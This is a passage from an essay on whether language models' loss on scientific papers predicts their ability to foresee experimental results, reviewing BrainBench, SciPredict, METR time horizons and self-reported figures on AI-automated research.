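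The obvious test is to train two models of the same size, one on papers alone and one on papers plus the records of the projects behind them, and compare how well they predict the results of new experiments. *Data Darwinism* found that papers helped its models more after another model had filled in the steps the papers skipped. This is only a partial precedent, because a language model can often reconstruct a missing line of algebra but not the outcome of an unreported experiment.

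If process records turn out to matter a great deal, forecasts of when AI will automate a science should give more weight to access to those records and less to compute. AI developers would have an advantage in their own field because their software logs almost every training run, while a chemistry group may record its failed syntheses in paper notebooks.

### From predicting papers to predicting results

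Loss on papers gives very little weight to whether a result is right. Suppose an experiment had two equally likely outcomes. A model that knows the actual outcome lowers its loss by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, when it first predicts the finding, which is 0.00012 nats per token over a 5,600-token paper. Epoch's median judge tolerates 93 nats of evidence per paper, so a model could guess at random on ten such findings and use up only 7 of those nats. Finding out whether a model can foresee results therefore requires measuring that directly.

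*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, an early attempt to test such predictions. Neuroscientists took 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 and changed the results, for instance by turning "decreases" into "increases" or swapping the roles of two brain regions, but left the background and methods unchanged. Test-takers saw both versions and had to pick the real one. The researchers counted the version with the lower perplexity as a language model's choice.

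The models answered 81.4% of questions correctly on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 human experts and 50% for guessing. The human average rose to 66.2% when counting only answers from people in the top fifth for self-reported expertise on each question. The models were right more often when the difference in perplexity was larger.

Luo and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the abstracts by looking for text that a model predicts well but an ordinary compression program compresses poorly. They found this sign of memorisation in the Gettysburg Address but not in the BrainBench abstracts. The models also did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones.

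A more serious weakness is that scientists write abstracts after they know the results. The background usually leads up to the finding, so it contains clues that would not exist before the experiment. Scores fell sharply when the researchers showed the models only the altered sentences, which indicates that the models use the surrounding text. But we can't tell from this whether they relied on the description of the method or on how the abstract was framed to fit the result.

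Accuracy depends on model size, but the pattern is incomplete. Luo, Sun and Love's 124-million-parameter model scored 63%, about the same as the human experts, and their two larger models scored higher. The 63% score required a tokenizer built for neuroscience, and training from scratch with GPT-2's ordinary tokenizer worked less well. Among the general models, those with 7 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones. Scores may level off, but a score of 81% on 200 questions has a standard error of almost three points, which could hide a slow improvement. Further training on the 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience raised one 7-billion-parameter model's score by 3%.

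In a later experiment, models with higher loss predicted results about as well. Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, trained the same three sizes of model on the neuroscience papers with every character in reverse order. Reversing a text doesn't change its entropy, because anyone can undo it. But the reversed models had higher perplexity at every size, on both held-out papers and BrainBench abstracts. If the two versions have the same number of tokens, the whole difference is reducible loss. The reversed models still scored slightly higher on BrainBench, though the difference could be due to chance.

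The comparison is inexact because each direction had its own tokenizer. It is still a problem for forecasts of scientific ability based on loss, since a higher loss did no visible harm here. Within each direction, larger models were more accurate. As with mathematics problems, loss may predict ability fairly well when only model size changes, but poorly when the training changes.

### Harder tests of foresight

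Predicting the result of an experiment is harder than choosing between two finished abstracts. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions based on experiments in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025. One question is about how the temperature and flow of a beam of cold rubidium atoms change when the trapping lasers get stronger. The correct answer is that the flow rises and the temperature hardly changes.

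Fifteen models scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%. About 40% of the questions are multiple-choice with three or four options, so a model that guessed on these and got everything else wrong would score 10% to 13%. Accuracy fell when the researchers asked the same questions without the options. The experts got 9% of the questions right in chemistry, 23% in biology and 26% in physics.

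The experts could tell which of their answers were likely to be right. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on questions they thought nobody could answer without doing the experiment to about 80% on those they thought most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however feasible they rated the question. On BrainBench, models had seemed more accurate when they were more confident, but the researchers there measured confidence from the probabilities inside the model, while Sehwag and colleagues asked for a rating from 1 to 5. Some of the difference may therefore come from how confidence was measured.

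Adding background facts chosen by experts raised accuracy by about three points on average. Background that the models wrote for themselves usually lowered it, so the models were poor at deciding which earlier work mattered.

Size made no visible difference between two Qwen3 models. The one with 32 billion parameters scored 17.0%, and the one with 235 billion scored 16.6%. Given the experts' background facts, they scored 19.1% and 20.3%. The standard error is about two points, and the larger model uses only about 22 billion of its parameters for any one token, so the comparison is weak evidence about scaling. The study's strongest models, such as Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, also have several successors by now.

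Other studies test whether models can forecast AI research, where results are easier to check. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), models had to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. Frontier models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance, even with a tool for finding papers. A system built for the task reached 63.6% accuracy in a test of how well it generalised. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a much larger training set for such forecasters, with 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 leaderboards. Its experiments used only 8-billion-parameter models, so they don't measure the effect of model size.

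*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) has models predict a benchmark score from a description of the experiment. To rule out leaked results, one test used 79 results from 52 new papers and collected the predictions before search engines had indexed the papers. This is the right design for a forecast of science, though a benchmark score is a much narrower target than a discovery. Social science may be easier to predict. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and others reported in *Nature* in 2026 that language models can predict the results of social science experiments, as cited in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026).

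A vague forecast of which ideas researchers will publish next is easier to fulfil than a precise one. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), Qwen2.5's forecasts matched later papers more often than other models' did, but they were also broader. The paper leaves open whether any model precisely anticipated new work.

A forecaster could fit a scaling law for predicting experimental results if someone tested a family of models, varying model size and training text separately, on open questions about experiments done after the models were trained. If accuracy kept rising with compute, models could replace many experiments. If it levelled off because the literature doesn't contain the answers, the pace of discovery would depend on how fast laboratories can work.

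Scaling laws for protein sequences or weather data would not fill this gap. They describe how well a model predicts nature, within one narrow kind of data. A protein model is trained on amino acid sequences that evolution produced, and a weather model's errors are differences between its forecasts and measured temperatures or winds. Epoch AI notes that specialised tools already give state-of-the-art predictions of molecular structure and weather. But a better weather model can't choose a research question or write up the answer, and the exponents of its scaling law can't be used to estimate how quickly a language model learns from papers.

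### What forecasters use instead

Most current forecasts do without the missing inputs and instead extend trends in compute and test scores. *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the training compute of the largest at the time of writing. It then extrapolates scores on benchmarks where models have already begun to improve. If these trends continue, by 2030 AI will write complex scientific software from a plain description, help mathematicians formalise proofs and answer open-ended questions about biology protocols.

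Under the laws in the table above, if compute grew 1,000-fold, experts would need three to five times as much text to recognise a model's writing, well short of 14 times as much. This doesn't contradict Epoch AI's projection, because a model can be very useful in research while its papers remain easy to recognise. The calculation also leaves out better algorithms.

Epoch AI says the method can't predict progress on tasks where scaling has not yet helped. Its example of such a task was to "autonomously prove a new substantive mathematical theorem". In October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unpublished model, many with proofs that a computer can check. Extrapolating from the benchmarks available before then would not have predicted when this would happen. For experimental science, *AI in 2030* forecasts slower change, since any drug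 that regulators approve by 2030 is already in development.

METR, an organisation that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, measures task length instead. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%. By May, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

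Going from tasks of 16 hours to a working month of 160 hours takes 3.3 doublings. That would take about ten months if each doubling takes 89 days, or about thirteen at the four-month doubling time Anthropic gives in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). This estimate requires neither the entropy of papers nor a slowdown factor, and it concerns work rather than imitation. But it extends the trend beyond what the tasks can measure, and a 50% success rate on tasks with a clear finish is very different from success in a month of research where nobody knows whether the question has an answer.

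AI developers also publish measures of how much of their own research AI does, all of them self-reported. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In *Research acceleration*, also from September, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

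These figures measure something closer to automated research than any model's loss on scientific papers does. But they come from companies that benefit if investors believe them, and outsiders can't repeat the measurements. They also cover a field in which an experiment is usually a program, so they can't replace a scaling law for chemistry or a test of how well models predict results in biology.

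Outside checks have so far been small. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a trend, but repeating the exercise with each new generation of models would. The same design would work in any science that can be done at a computer.
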